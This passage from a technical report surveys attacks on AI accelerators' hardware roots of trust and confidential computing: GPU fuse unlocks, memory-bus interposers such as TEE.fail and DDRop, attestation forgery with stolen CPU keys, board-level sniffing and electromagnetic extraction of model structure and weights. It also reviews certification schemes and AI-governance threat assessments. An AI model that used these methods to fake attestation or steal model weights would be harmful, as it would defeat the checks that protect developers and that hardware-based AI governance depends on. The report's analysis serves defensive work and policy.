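### How far the case carries over to newer accelerators

The GA100 predates the FSP and the confidential computing that Nvidia introduced with Hopper. Neither Pry nor Kate reported stealing an identity key or tried to forge an attestation report. The case is therefore weak evidence about the security of keys, but it shows that owners can remove usage limits that Nvidia had described as permanent. This bears directly on proposals to use fuses to cap what an accelerator can do.

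Attestation might expose a similar attack on an H100 to a remote customer, but not if the owner uses the card privately. A government that wanted to enforce a usage limit would need regular reports from the chip that cover the fuses that set the limit.

King of Computer Media relays a broader warning from Pry's paper that confidential computing on the H100 and Blackwell also relies on heavy-secure firmware, so a similar memory error there could let a hostile server operator into the protected environment. Hubbard (2026), in *gpu*, a patch for Nvidia's Linux driver, describes the FSP as a Falcon that takes over SEC2's role in starting Hopper and Blackwell chips. This change in the boot sequence does not remove the concern, because the newer root of trust belongs to the same processor family as the one Pry attacked.

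The FSP may not have the same bug, even though it belongs to the same processor family. It runs different firmware, which Nvidia may have compiled with better protections. Pry recommends that vendors show buyers an analysis that tracks data copied directly into a security processor's memory. Ordinary analysis tools miss these copies because the code for them looks like a few register writes. This analysis would be a practical way to find out whether the FSP has the same weakness.

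Owners have also unlocked newer consumer cards in software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* describes firmware exploits that remove a half-speed limit on some AI arithmetic. On an RTX 4090, from the consumer generation that Nvidia sold alongside Hopper, the peak rate doubled from 165.6 to 331.6 trillion operations a second. One owner measured a smaller gain of 12% to 34% in matrix multiplication. None of these unlocking projects supports the RTX 50 series, which uses Blackwell. One project's developer calls it out of scope, so the lack of support doesn't show how well Blackwell would resist.

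All of these unlocks except Kate's used software, as did the tests that Gu and colleagues ran on the H100 before reporting their findings to Nvidia. Kate physically attacked the die of a data-centre GPU and reached the fuse controller, but not the keys of a root of trust. None of these reports describes a physical attack on Hopper, Blackwell or a later generation, so they don't show whether one would succeed.

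For Kate's attack to work on an H100, a glitch would have to reach the fuse controller and unlock writing, and burning more fuses would have to enable features. Nvidia could have prevented any of these conditions, but it has not said whether Hopper's fault countermeasures cover the fuse controller.

An attacker would also need chips to practise on. The mining card contained the A100's die and was available for as little as $250, whereas the same researcher working on an H100 would risk a card worth tens of thousands of dollars with every permanent mistake. A manufacturer gives up the protection of a high price when it sells rejected dies cheaply under another name.

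## System tests: attacks that leave the root of trust intact

Weights and users' data usually reach a GPU through the server's CPU and its memory, which the GPU's root of trust does not control. Customers also rely on an attestation report from the CPU when deciding whether to send this data. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks on these servers' memory. Each uses an interposer between the CPU and a memory module, and none requires opening or glitching a security processor.

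### Why encrypted memory still leaks

The confidential-computing modes of Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt protected data in memory, so the wires to a memory module carry it only as ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the leak to deterministic encryption, in which the ciphertext *C* depends on only three things:

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*)

Here *K* is the key, *a* the physical address and *P* the data. While the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone monitoring the wires cannot decrypt it, but can see when a value at an address repeats.

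WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses these repeats to build what Intel calls a ciphertext-to-plaintext dictionary. The attacker controls the server's software, so they can write known values to an address and record the ciphertext of each. When a protected program later writes to the same address, the attacker looks up the resulting ciphertext in the dictionary to find the value.

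A complete dictionary for one 128-bit block would need about 3 × 10³⁸ entries, but many blocks hold data with few possible values. If signing code stores its secret nonce in five-bit pieces, each in its own block, the attacker needs only 32 entries for each address. Once they have the whole nonce, they can calculate the private key with the equation that Lomne and Roche used against the Titan token.

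Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to change addresses on their way to the memory, so that two addresses the CPU treats as different lead to the same place. The attacker can then reach protected contents through an address they are allowed to use. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes against an earlier attack of this kind, BadRAM, and the CPU now checks for such duplicates at start-up. Battering RAM's interposer leaves addresses unchanged until that check is over, then starts redirecting them. The attack gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by Intel's SGX. KU Leuven says the hardware costs less than 50 euros.

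WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory. In October 2025 the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which, as SecurityWeek reported, listens to traffic between the CPU and DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. The team said its equipment cost under $1,000, and they had to slow the memory bus so that second-hand laboratory equipment could keep up. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from other software on the machine, but according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail bypasses this because it reads the ciphertext directly from the wires.

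TEE.fail affected Intel and AMD differently, and a separated security processor probably explains part of the difference. On Intel servers, a protected program on the main cores signs the attestation reports, so its working data passes through ordinary memory. TEE.fail recovered Intel's attestation keys from that memory. On AMD servers, the AMD Secure Processor signs the reports, and it has its own memory on the die. The attack extracted secrets from AMD's virtual machines but apparently not the key that signs AMD's reports.

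That advantage applies only to attacks on the memory bus. Buhren and colleagues had already extracted AMD's signing secrets with a voltage glitch, and in 2026 *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a way to extract the root secret from Zen 3 servers using only software. The same paper notes that attacks on memory are generally easier than fault injection.

### How a stolen CPU key defeated Nvidia's checks

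A careful customer asks for two reports before sending weights to a rented H100. One comes from the GPU, and the other comes from the CPU and covers the virtual machine and its Nvidia driver.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign a CPU report that describes a clean virtual machine that doesn't exist. The customer trusts the report and sets up an encrypted connection to an ordinary program that the attacker controls. This program receives the weights before they reach any GPU, so the protections inside the GPU can't keep them from the attacker.

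The attacker still needs a valid GPU report, but doesn't need the GPU's key to get one. They could forward the customer's challenge to a genuine H100 in confidential mode and return its answer. The random number in the challenge proves that the report is new, but not that the GPU is attached to the machine described in the CPU's report. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can run GPU workloads without the protection of a trusted execution environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

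Binding the reports together would make it harder to forward a report from a borrowed GPU. The GPU would include the identity of the virtual machine it is connected to in its signed report, and the customer would reject a pair of reports that did not match. However, an attacker with the CPU's key could still plug a genuine GPU into their own server and obtain a matching pair for a false virtual machine.

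A stolen key also works away from the machine it came from. Someone could buy one server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a trustworthy host in a data centre. Intel could revoke the key, but would first have to learn of the theft.

One response is to verify who runs the machine as well as which processor is in it. *TEE Anchor* proposes an endorsement from the organisation responsible for the server. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to verify that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. A key extracted from a privately bought server should then fail the check. However, the customer has to trust the people who guard the building, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

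Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, accelerators would instead authenticate one another without help from the host, so the connections between GPUs would no longer rely on the CPU's key. The customer would also need a direct encrypted connection to an accelerator to keep the weights away from a compromised CPU.

### Making writes disappear

The first three attacks either read the memory bus or redirected its addresses. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described an interposer that makes the memory discard selected writes. The interposer causes the memory module to reject a command as faulty and hides the error message from the CPU. The old data stays in place, and the CPU later reads it as if it were current.

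Encryption does not stop an attacker from replaying old ciphertext, because the old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. Preventing replay requires *freshness*, a guarantee that the data read from an address is the data last written there. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect virtual machines, do not provide it, and neither does the server version of SGX.

The parts for one interposer cost $159 when the researchers built ten, not counting labour or research costs. The interposer runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. After installing it, the attacker works entirely in software, but they must already control the server's operating system or the hypervisor, the program that manages its virtual machines.

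On TDX, the researchers attacked the page tables, which record the physical memory each virtual machine may use. Trusted firmware clears a new table by writing empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps its old contents, which the attacker can prepare in advance. The attacker's own virtual machine then gains access to any physical address, and this step works every time.

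With that access, an attacker could switch on another virtual machine's debug mode. The debug setting is encrypted with a key the attacker doesn't have, so anything they write there decrypts to noise and has a 50% chance of turning the setting on. They would succeed within five attempts about 97% of the time. The attacker can then copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore the original data, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged.

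TDX's stricter mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks this attack on other people's virtual machines, but attackers can still change the launch measurement of their own virtual machine because they are working under that machine's key. They can start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its measurement with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then puts the false measurement into a valid report.

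This produces the same kind of false evidence as a stolen key, but the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. An attacker could presumably connect a genuine GPU to the false virtual machine and persuade a customer to send their weights. The published demonstrations are on CPUs, so extending the attack to accelerators is an inference, but the attack would not require a weakness in the GPU.

### Who is responsible for the memory bus

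SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD acknowledge the findings but place the attack outside their threat models because it needs physical access. It also reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP than on Intel's TDX, and that neither has a simple software patch.

AMD had responded the same way to the earlier attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said that it did not plan any mitigation for TEE.fail. It gave the Battering RAM researchers the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its view that such attacks are out of scope.

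Nvidia's threat model, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, covers interposers on the CPU's memory bus but leaves protection against them to the CPU makers, both of which decline to promise it. A customer who reads only Nvidia's threat model would therefore expect more protection than the whole system provides.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, supply-chain tampering and legally compelled access as ways to get an interposer into a server. Confidential computing is meant to protect customers against all three. Excluding such attacks is easier to defend for an owner who runs their own models in a guarded building, since they have no reason to attack their own weights.

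### The price of fresh memory

Encryption that changes with every write would defeat the dictionary attack. The CPU could keep a counter *n* for each piece of memory and increase it at each write:

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *n*, *P*)

The same data would then produce a different ciphertext each time. To also prevent an attacker from restoring old data, the CPU has to know the current value of *n*, and the attacker must not be able to restore the old counter along with the data.

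This takes a lot of extra storage when the memory is large. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of counters, far too many to fit inside the CPU. The counters therefore must be stored in the same exposed memory, protected by further counters. Each level is an eighth the size of the one below, so reaching a single value inside the CPU takes about a dozen levels. The CPU can cache the upper levels, but some reads would still need several extra trips to memory.

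According to *TEE Anchor*, Intel's version of SGX for personal computers varied its encryption at every write and resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. As of 2026, *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a cheaper approach that protects the interface between the CPU and the memory modules. It assumes an attacker can tamper with any component outside the processor chip, including the bus and the modules. Both approaches would need new hardware, so neither can protect servers already in use.

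Even fresh encryption would leave some information exposed on the wires. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues recovered detailed patterns of memory use from unencrypted addresses, although they could see a request only when the data was missing from the CPU's cache. *SecDDR* leaves address traffic out of scope. To hide it, the CPU would have to encrypt the addresses and disguise the pattern of requests, which would slow the system further.

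### Reading and replacing parts of the board

An attacker can similarly target the rest of the circuit board by intercepting a signal between two chips, adding a component that changes the signal, or substituting one of the chips. Substituting a chip requires more knowledge of the link than intercepting a signal, because the attacker must not only understand the messages but also produce replies that the other chip accepts.

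TPM bus sniffing is the best-known case of interception. By default, a separate TPM chip sends BitLocker's disk key unencrypted to the CPU over the board's wiring. In 2024 a researcher known as stacksmashing read the key from an older Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds, using a board that cost less than $10. The TPM worked as designed and its internal secrets stayed safe, but the attacker could decrypt the disk.

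Encrypting the link would fix this directly. An accelerator would have the same problem if an external root of trust stored the key to a model's weights and sent it across the board unencrypted.

The Tom's Hardware article *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that researchers at the Technical University of Berlin combined modification with impersonation. Many computers store a count of wrong PIN entries in a flash chip on the motherboard and slow further attempts after 32 failures. Some of Winbond's flash chips use a secret key to authenticate commands that increase the count. The researchers used a voltage glitch to make a chip reveal this key, then put a cheap interposer in front of the chip. The interposer confirmed each command but left the count unchanged.

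Guessing a six-digit PIN would normally take 19 years at one attempt every ten minutes. The attacks reduced this to about 20 days. Authentication between the two chips did not help once the researchers had extracted the shared key from the less protected chip. Only replacing the flash chip removes the weakness.

The attack was simpler on machines whose flash lacked rollback protection. The researchers copied the flash while the count was low and wrote the copy back when they had used up their attempts. This is the same weakness as in DDRop, but in another kind of memory. The old data is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the computer accepts it. An accelerator that kept a usage allowance in external flash could be vulnerable to the same attack. Checking that the data is current would be practical here because the chip has to protect only one counter, for example by burning a fuse from time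 to time.

### A counterfeit root-of-trust chip

A poster on Nvidia's developer forum claims that an attacker could replace the H100's external root-of-trust chip with a counterfeit. The replacement is plausible because the chip sits on the board and its type is publicly known. The attacker's gain would depend on the second signature check, which the FSP performs on the accelerator's die.

A counterfeit that approves everything does little for the attacker, because the FSP should still reject altered firmware and any old version that the revocation fuses block. The counterfeit also lacks the accelerator's identity key, so it cannot sign reports as the GPU.

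A more sophisticated counterfeit flash could deliver genuine firmware for the signature check and altered firmware when the chip reads the flash again to run it. This would work only if the FSP reads the same data twice. Gu and colleagues found that the FSP copies the GSP's loader before checking it, which prevents this swap for firmware from the server. Public documents don't show whether the FSP handles firmware from the card's flash in the same way.

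The counterfeit would be more useful to an attacker who also glitches the FSP, because it leaves them only one check to defeat. With a chip in that position, they would also know exactly when the accelerator reads its firmware, which would help them time the glitch.

Somebody could therefore replace the chip, as the forum claim says, but this alone should not give them control of the accelerator. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on an H100. A genuine external chip can attest to itself over the board's management link, so an operator who regularly requests this attestation could detect a counterfeit that lacks the right key. A remote customer would need that evidence in the attestation they receive, but a dishonest operator might forward the request to a genuine chip on another board.

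### What the compute cores radiate

An attacker can also learn about a model without tapping any wire. A GPU runs a neural network one layer at a time, and layers differ in how much power they use and for how long. The changing current produces a magnetic field.

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recorded this field with a cheap induction sensor. The GPU pauses briefly between steps to synchronize its parallel parts, and the signal drops sharply at each pause, marking where one step ends and the next begins. A trained classifier then identified the kind of step from the signal between drops.

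ModelSpy, published in 2026, recovered models' layer structure from several metres away with up to 97.6% accuracy, but it did not recover the weights. Training determines the weights, so two models with identical layers can have entirely different abilities, and the layer structure alone is not enough to copy a model.

A competitor could still use the blueprint to learn design choices that a developer had kept secret, and an attacker could use it to build a similar network for testing inputs that might mislead the original. The blueprint is of little use if the developer has already published the design.

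The 97.6% figure is also a best case. If it applied to each layer separately and the errors were independent, an attacker would get every layer of a 100-layer network right only about 9% of the time. But large language models repeat the same block many times, so an attacker could correct many errors by comparing the repetitions.

*Kraken* (2026) targets the model's weights. It applies correlation power analysis to electromagnetic emissions, extending earlier close-range work on GPUs to language models and to measurements from farther away. Recovering weights is a more serious threat than learning the layer structure, but recovering some weights is far from stealing a large model. An attacker who recovered a thousand weights a second would need about 32 years to extract a model with a trillion weights.

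The root of trust plays no part in any of these attacks. Encrypting memory and links doesn't help either, because the compute cores have to work on decrypted data. A metal enclosure that blocks radio waves would weaken the signal, but it needs openings for cooling and cables. In a data centre, the emissions of neighbouring accelerators would also overlap, but an owner studying one card can run it alone.

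### Remedies and memory inside the package

The last column of the table shows whether each attack would also work against memory inside an accelerator's package, assuming the attacker does not open the package.

| Attack | Equipment cost | What the attacker gets | Remedy | Works on in-package memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | – | Intel attestation keys | Encryption that changes at every write | No |
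| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Protected memory contents | Memory integrity with freshness | No |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, secrets of AMD virtual machines | Encryption that changes at every write | No |
| Forwarding a GPU's report | One stolen CPU key | False proof that a GPU is protecting the work | Binding CPU and GPU attestation, with a trustworthy CPU key | Does not depend on memory |
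| DDRop | $159 in parts | Protected memory contents, forged measurements | Memory integrity with freshness | No |
| TPM bus sniffing | Under $10 | Disk key | Link encryption | Does not depend on memory |
| Flash impersonation | Low | Unlimited PIN guesses | Better key protection in the flash chip | Does not depend on memory |
| Counterfeit external chip | – | Removal of one firmware check | Authentication of the chip, tamper-responsive enclosure | Does not depend on memory |
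| ModelSpy | – | Layer structure | Shielded enclosure | Yes |

A tamper-responsive enclosure that erases keys when someone opens it could make all the attacks on the server's wiring harder. It would have to react immediately, because DDRop can be installed in minutes. Technicians also need to open servers to replace failed parts, and each time they would need a secure way to disable the tamper response and inspect the machine afterwards. An interposer installed before the enclosure is sealed would remain inside.

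The H100's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the compute die, so there is no socket where an attacker could insert an interposer, no board-level wiring that carries its data and addresses, and no separate memory module that a supplier could replace. The CPU's memory, the firmware flash, and the links between CPU and GPU and between servers remain exposed.

Designers also cannot fit everything into the package. Language models store intermediate results in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. According to HotHardware's *AMD MI455X Could Combine HBM4 And LPDDR For Massive AI Memory Capacity*, Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers can keep this cache in up to 1.5 terabytes of memory attached to the CPU and copy it back to the GPU when needed. The article speculates, from a product video, that AMD's MI455X has similar memory beside the accelerator. Data derived from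 users' conversations would then leave the GPU's package again, and its safety would depend on whether the outer memory's encryption guarantees freshness.

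## Certification: what independent evaluation shows

Certificates are the main positive evidence on how well separated roots of trust resist physical attack, because published attacks cover only the chips that failed. Certification laboratories also attack chips, and a certificate means that a chip withstood what a competent team tried in a limited time.

Common Criteria, an international standard, is the most demanding widely used scheme. The manufacturer states what a product protects and against whom, an accredited laboratory tests those claims, and a public body such as BSI issues the certificate. Certificates usually list an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which largely reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design and its development. Resistance to attack has its own scale, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5.

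### How a laboratory scores an attack

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the scoring method in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*. The agency's download page lists the final version of December 2025 as the one that applies.

The laboratory gives each successful attack two scores, one for identification and one for exploitation. Identification means developing the attack and demonstrating it for the first time. Exploitation means repeating it on another chip, using written instructions from whoever developed the attack. The sum of the two scores is the attack potential. A chip passes AVA_VAN.5 only if every successful attack scores at least 31, and AVA_VAN.4 only if every one scores at least 25.

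An attack's points depend on the time and expertise it takes, how closely the maker guards the information it requires, how many chips it uses up and what equipment it needs. Equipment that costs up to €10,000, such as a voltage-glitching station, is "standard". Equipment that costs between €10,000 and €200,000 is "specialised", which covers most laser benches and equipment for recording electromagnetic emissions. More expensive equipment, such as a high-end focused ion beam, is "bespoke". The laboratory adds points if it used "open samples", which are test chips that let it run its own code or switch off some protections.

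EUCLEAK, NinjaLab's electromagnetic attack on Infineon's security chips, is a good worked example because Roche published the times and prices. The table uses ENISA's point scale to rate EUCLEAK and the voltage glitch on AMD's EPYC processors. The category choices for both attacks are estimates, and the scale is not meant for server processors.

| Factor | EUCLEAK, identification | EUCLEAK, exploitation | EPYC glitch, identification | EPYC glitch, exploitation |
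|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (over a month) | 3 (under a day) | 5 (over a month) | 3 (under a day) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the chip | 0 (public) | 0 | 0 (public) | 0 |
| Chips needed | 0 (under 10) | 0 | 0 (under 10) | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) | 1 (standard) | 2 (standard) |
| Open samples | 0 | – | 0 | – |
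| Subtotal | 13 | 9 | 11 | 7 |

EUCLEAK scores 22 and the EPYC glitch 18. A stricter evaluator might decide that EUCLEAK took experts in two fields to develop and an expert to repeat, and add two points for the smart card that Roche practised on. Those changes would raise EUCLEAK's score to 28, still short of 31.

### What the score leaves out

The score counts identification and exploitation once each. For someone attacking many identical chips, the exploitation score is a better guide than the total to how hard each additional chip is to attack. For EUCLEAK, exploitation accounts for 9 of the 22 points.

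The points for chips depend on how many are used up, not their price. Using up 50 chips in the identification phase earns two points whether they are smart cards or data-centre accelerators. The scale therefore understates the cost of an attack that destroys many accelerators.

The rating also gives points for secrecy. If an attack requires design data that only a few of the maker's employees can see, it scores nine points for that in identification, and none if the design is public. OpenTitan and Caliptra would therefore need stronger protection than a closed design to reach the same total. This seems fair, since a leak could suddenly remove the closed design's advantage.

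Whether an attack counts as practical depends on how people use the product. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys the operator deactivates within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is then useless, and the chip automatically gets a "High" rating. An accelerator's owner who attacks their own chip will not report it missing, so the same hardware could deserve a lower rating in a data centre than in a card.

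### EUCLEAK as a test of the method

Roche estimates that the vulnerable code and the chips that ran it went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the other chips. Certifiers also approved nearly 30 smaller updates to existing certificates. None of these reviews exposed the flaw. The basic equipment for the attack cost about €10,000. Roche used an oscilloscope worth another €30,000 on the YubiKey, but was confident that the cheaper oscilloscope would have been enough. An attacker needs the opened device for a few minutes, followed by up to a day of calculation.

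Certification rates the effort an attack requires, which is how ENISA defines the score, and does not promise that attacks are impossible. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate means that the laboratory knows of no successful attack scoring below 31. Any reasonable scoring puts EUCLEAK below 31, so even by this measure the chips should have failed if an evaluator had found the attack.

The 80 evaluations were also far from 80 independent attempts. If each had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

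1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%

Either the chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations shared a blind spot. Both are plausible. Many of the evaluations covered close relatives of the same chip. Under ENISA's rules, a laboratory evaluating a product built on a certified chip must rely on the earlier results and not repeat that work. Roche found no earlier side-channel attack on this form of the extended Euclidean algorithm, and quotes a 2020 paper that described the algorithm as safe. Laboratories must consider a catalogue of known attacks, but this attack was not yet known when they did the evaluations.

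Evaluators also have limited time. ENISA expects testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months for all kinds of attack combined. NinjaLab's project took two years, with long pauses. However, a laboratory can read the source code, which NinjaLab could not, so it could have seen the 32-bit random number directly instead of deducing it from measurements.

Like EUCLEAK, the flaws ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail let attackers recover private keys from certified products, some with high assurance levels (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023, *sec-certs*). The paper adds that unclear relationships between certificates make it hard to work out which certified products such a flaw affects.

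After Roche asked about other affected products, BSI confirmed three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated software. In March 2025, Roche listed new library versions for most of Infineon's chip families, but none for the oldest families. Most chips already in use can't receive the new library. Infineon had offered Roche a patched TPM to check, but he declined because he couldn't verify the fix without the source code. He left verification to the certification laboratories, so confidence in the fix depends on the same process that missed the flaw.

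A buyer also has to match the certificate to the exact combination of chip and software. *Yubikey cloning attack* (heise online) quotes BSI as saying the flaw affects only Infineon chips used with Infineon's own cryptographic libraries.

The certificates still have value. The EPYC glitch took only cheap equipment and a short search for settings, while Roche needed specialised equipment and far longer. The two targets differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to certification, but preparing for a laboratory that will attack the product gives a manufacturer a strong reason to remove the cheap attacks.

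### The physical levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which can be single chips, circuit boards or whole boxes. It has four levels of physical security, and most of their requirements concern the casing.

Level 1 requires only production-grade components. At Level 2, the casing or coating must be opaque and show traces of tampering. Level 3 requires a hard coating or a strong enclosure that is likely to damage the module if an attacker removes it, and a module with covers or doors must erase its keys when they are opened. The module must also respond safely to voltages and temperatures outside its normal range, which the maker can show by testing. Level 4 requires active protection against such conditions and documented protection against induced faults. At this level, a module made of several chips also needs an envelope that detects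 penetration and triggers erasure.

The standard treats side-channel attacks separately, as "non-invasive" attacks. NIST had not approved any pass criteria for them when it began issuing FIPS 140-3 certificates, so a Level 3 certificate may involve no test of power or electromagnetic leakage. Passing a test at unusual but steady voltages is also weak evidence that a chip can withstand a glitch lasting a fraction of a microsecond.

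A tougher casing can add little protection, as the YubiKey 5 shows. The FIPS version was one of the hardest to open, and Roche's colleague destroyed it in an admittedly careless attempt. But it contained the same model of Infineon chip as the rest of the series, with the same flaw.

### Which roots of trust hold certificates

Separate security chips have the strongest certification record. BSI (2026) certified an Infineon security chip at EAL 6 with AVA_VAN.5 after the German laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik tested it. According to the certificate, other countries accept such results only up to EAL 2 under the worldwide recognition agreement, so an American buyer may have to judge the rest of the evidence for itself. Infineon's TPMs are certified at AVA_VAN.4.

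Blocks built into a larger chip can also pass physical testing. PSA Certified's *Infineon Edge Protect Secure Enclave Certificates* (2025) records a Level 4 certificate for a security block that Infineon uses in microcontrollers. The block's listed features include duplicated processing, tamper detection, and protection against side-channel and fault attacks. PSA Certified (2024) describes the scheme in general as a fixed-time evaluation for connected devices that need protection against scalable software attacks, so a product with a lower-level PSA certificate may not have been tested against physical attacks.

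| Root of trust | Placement | Public certificate that covers physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon security chips | Separate chip | Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.5 |
| Infineon TPMs | Separate chip | Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.4 |
| Infineon Edge Protect | Block inside a microcontroller | PSA Certified Level 4 |
| OpenTitan silicon | Separate chip or integrated block | None apparent |
| Microchip CEC1736, on some H100 boards | Separate chip | None apparent |
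| Nvidia's FSP | Block on the accelerator die | None apparent |
| Accelerators with Caliptra | Block on the accelerator die | None apparent |

The last four entries are weak evidence about the hardware, because manufacturers can pay for tests without publishing the results, and a certificate can list a product under an internal code that outsiders don't recognise. But buyers can't rely on unpublished tests, so accelerator roots of trust currently lack the independent evidence that exists for bank cards.

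Vendors may offer other kinds of assurance. In NIST's algorithm tests, a laboratory gives an implementation sample inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Infineon's vulnerable library produced correct signatures, so such a test could not have revealed EUCLEAK. In a firmware review, such as those under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme for data-centre hardware, an independent team examines the code. The team could catch a missing length check like the one Pry exploited on the GA100, but they cannot tell from the code how much a circuit radiates or how it behaves during a glitch.

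### What a certified chip would mean for an accelerator

If Nvidia replaced the external chip on its boards with one certified at AVA_VAN.5, the certificate would be good evidence that extracting a key from that chip is difficult. It would not cover the identity key in the accelerator's own fuses, the FSP's signature check, or the wiring between the accelerator and the external chip.

ENISA's scale shows how large that gap can be. Reading a BitLocker key from the wires beside a TPM takes under a minute with cheap equipment. Even if an expert spent several weeks developing the attack, it would score 9 points for identification and 4 for exploitation, and a total of 13 is too low for any rating. A more secure TPM would not raise the score, because the attacker never touches the chip's interior.

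Common Criteria has a procedure for this problem, called composite evaluation. The laboratory accepts the chip's certificate and attacks the product built on the chip, exploiting any failure to follow the chip maker's security instructions. ENISA allows one to three person-months for this work at AVA_VAN.5. A composite evaluation of an accelerator would have to include both the link between the chips and the code on the accelerator's die that acts on the external chip's decision. No accelerator appears to have a public certificate from such an evaluation.

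Certification gives manufacturers a practical reason to separate the root of trust. Roche attributes the strength of security chips partly to their simplicity, and notes that makers keep selling older technology because certification takes a long time. Accelerator makers release new generations too quickly to repeat a full evaluation for each die. A small external chip can stay the same for several generations and keep its certificate, while an on-die block needs new tests whenever the surrounding chip changes.

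## Expert threat assessments: how far separation can be relied on

Accelerators lack public certificates, so anyone who plans to rely on their roots of trust has to depend on expert judgement. Researchers have assessed these roots of trust for guarding model weights, enforcing export or licence limits on chips, and verifying agreements between states. None of the assessments reports a new attack on an accelerator, and all predate the GA100 unlocks of 2026.

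The expert assessments rely mostly on second-hand evidence about physical attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It cites experiments with tamper-sensing enclosures and electromagnetic measurements, but says that nobody has tested anti-tamper techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews published proposals and cites past attacks on Intel's SGX and experience with smart cards. Ansari describes the ratings as personal assessments. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues cites other standards, Nvidia's documents and a research design for confidential computing, but no laboratory attack on a chip.

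O'Gara and colleagues expect two benefits from a separate cryptographic module, whether it has its own chip or shares a die. Flaws in the main processor are less likely to expose the module's key, and a small, simple circuit leaves less room for mistakes. Its small size also makes formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, more realistic. Neither benefit stops an attacker from glitching or probing the module, so O'Gara and colleagues call for separate work on physical tampering and side channels. They add that a module's output is only as trustworthy as its input. If an attacker corrupts the meter that counts a chip's operations, the module will still produce a valid signature for the wrong count.

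### Three tiers of adversary

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" is not a yes-or-no property and sorts attackers into three tiers.

| Tier | Attacker | Likely methods | What protection should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Modified firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| 2 | Well-funded non-state groups in permissive countries | Power analysis, electromagnetic measurement, voltage glitches | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
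| 3 | States with failure-analysis laboratories | Ion-beam editing, probing, backdoors added during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

The line between tiers 1 and 2 now looks too favorable to the defender. The glitching equipment for AMD's EPYC processors cost about $42, and Kate unlocked her mining cards with a circuit board that an AI model had designed. A company with thousands of restricted accelerators could afford much more than this, yet Ansari expects companies to rely mostly on software.

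For tier 3, Ansari argues that even a state could not economically edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture more serious because it spreads to a whole production run. The argument about scale works for attacks that must change every chip, but it is weaker for theft, because a state that wants one model's weights may need to compromise only one machine.

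### Guarding model weights

Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to require an integrated root of trust in their purchase contracts for accelerators, with an identity key from the factory and a dedicated key store that the host computer cannot read. Buyers would also require memory isolation controlled by the accelerator, encrypted links, checks on all code that runs, and tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in readable form, "not just the root-of-trust components". Under the draft, each organisation would choose its own form of tamper protection.

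Even with these features, Thiergart and colleagues do not rely on the chip alone. The accelerators sit in a guarded building where two people with security clearance must be present at all times. The racks that process the most sensitive models have shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. That would make it far harder to take a measurement like ModelSpy's from outside the rack.

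A hardware limit on outgoing data also restricts how much a thief could send over the network if every other defence failed. At one megabit per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days. The draft doesn't specify a rate, and the method works only if the model is much larger than the legitimate outputs that have to leave.

Before accepting a delivery, the buyer would test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they block the host from protected memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned code. A chip that passes these tests can still be vulnerable to glitching. Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection, with methods such as X-ray imaging, before first use and periodically afterwards.

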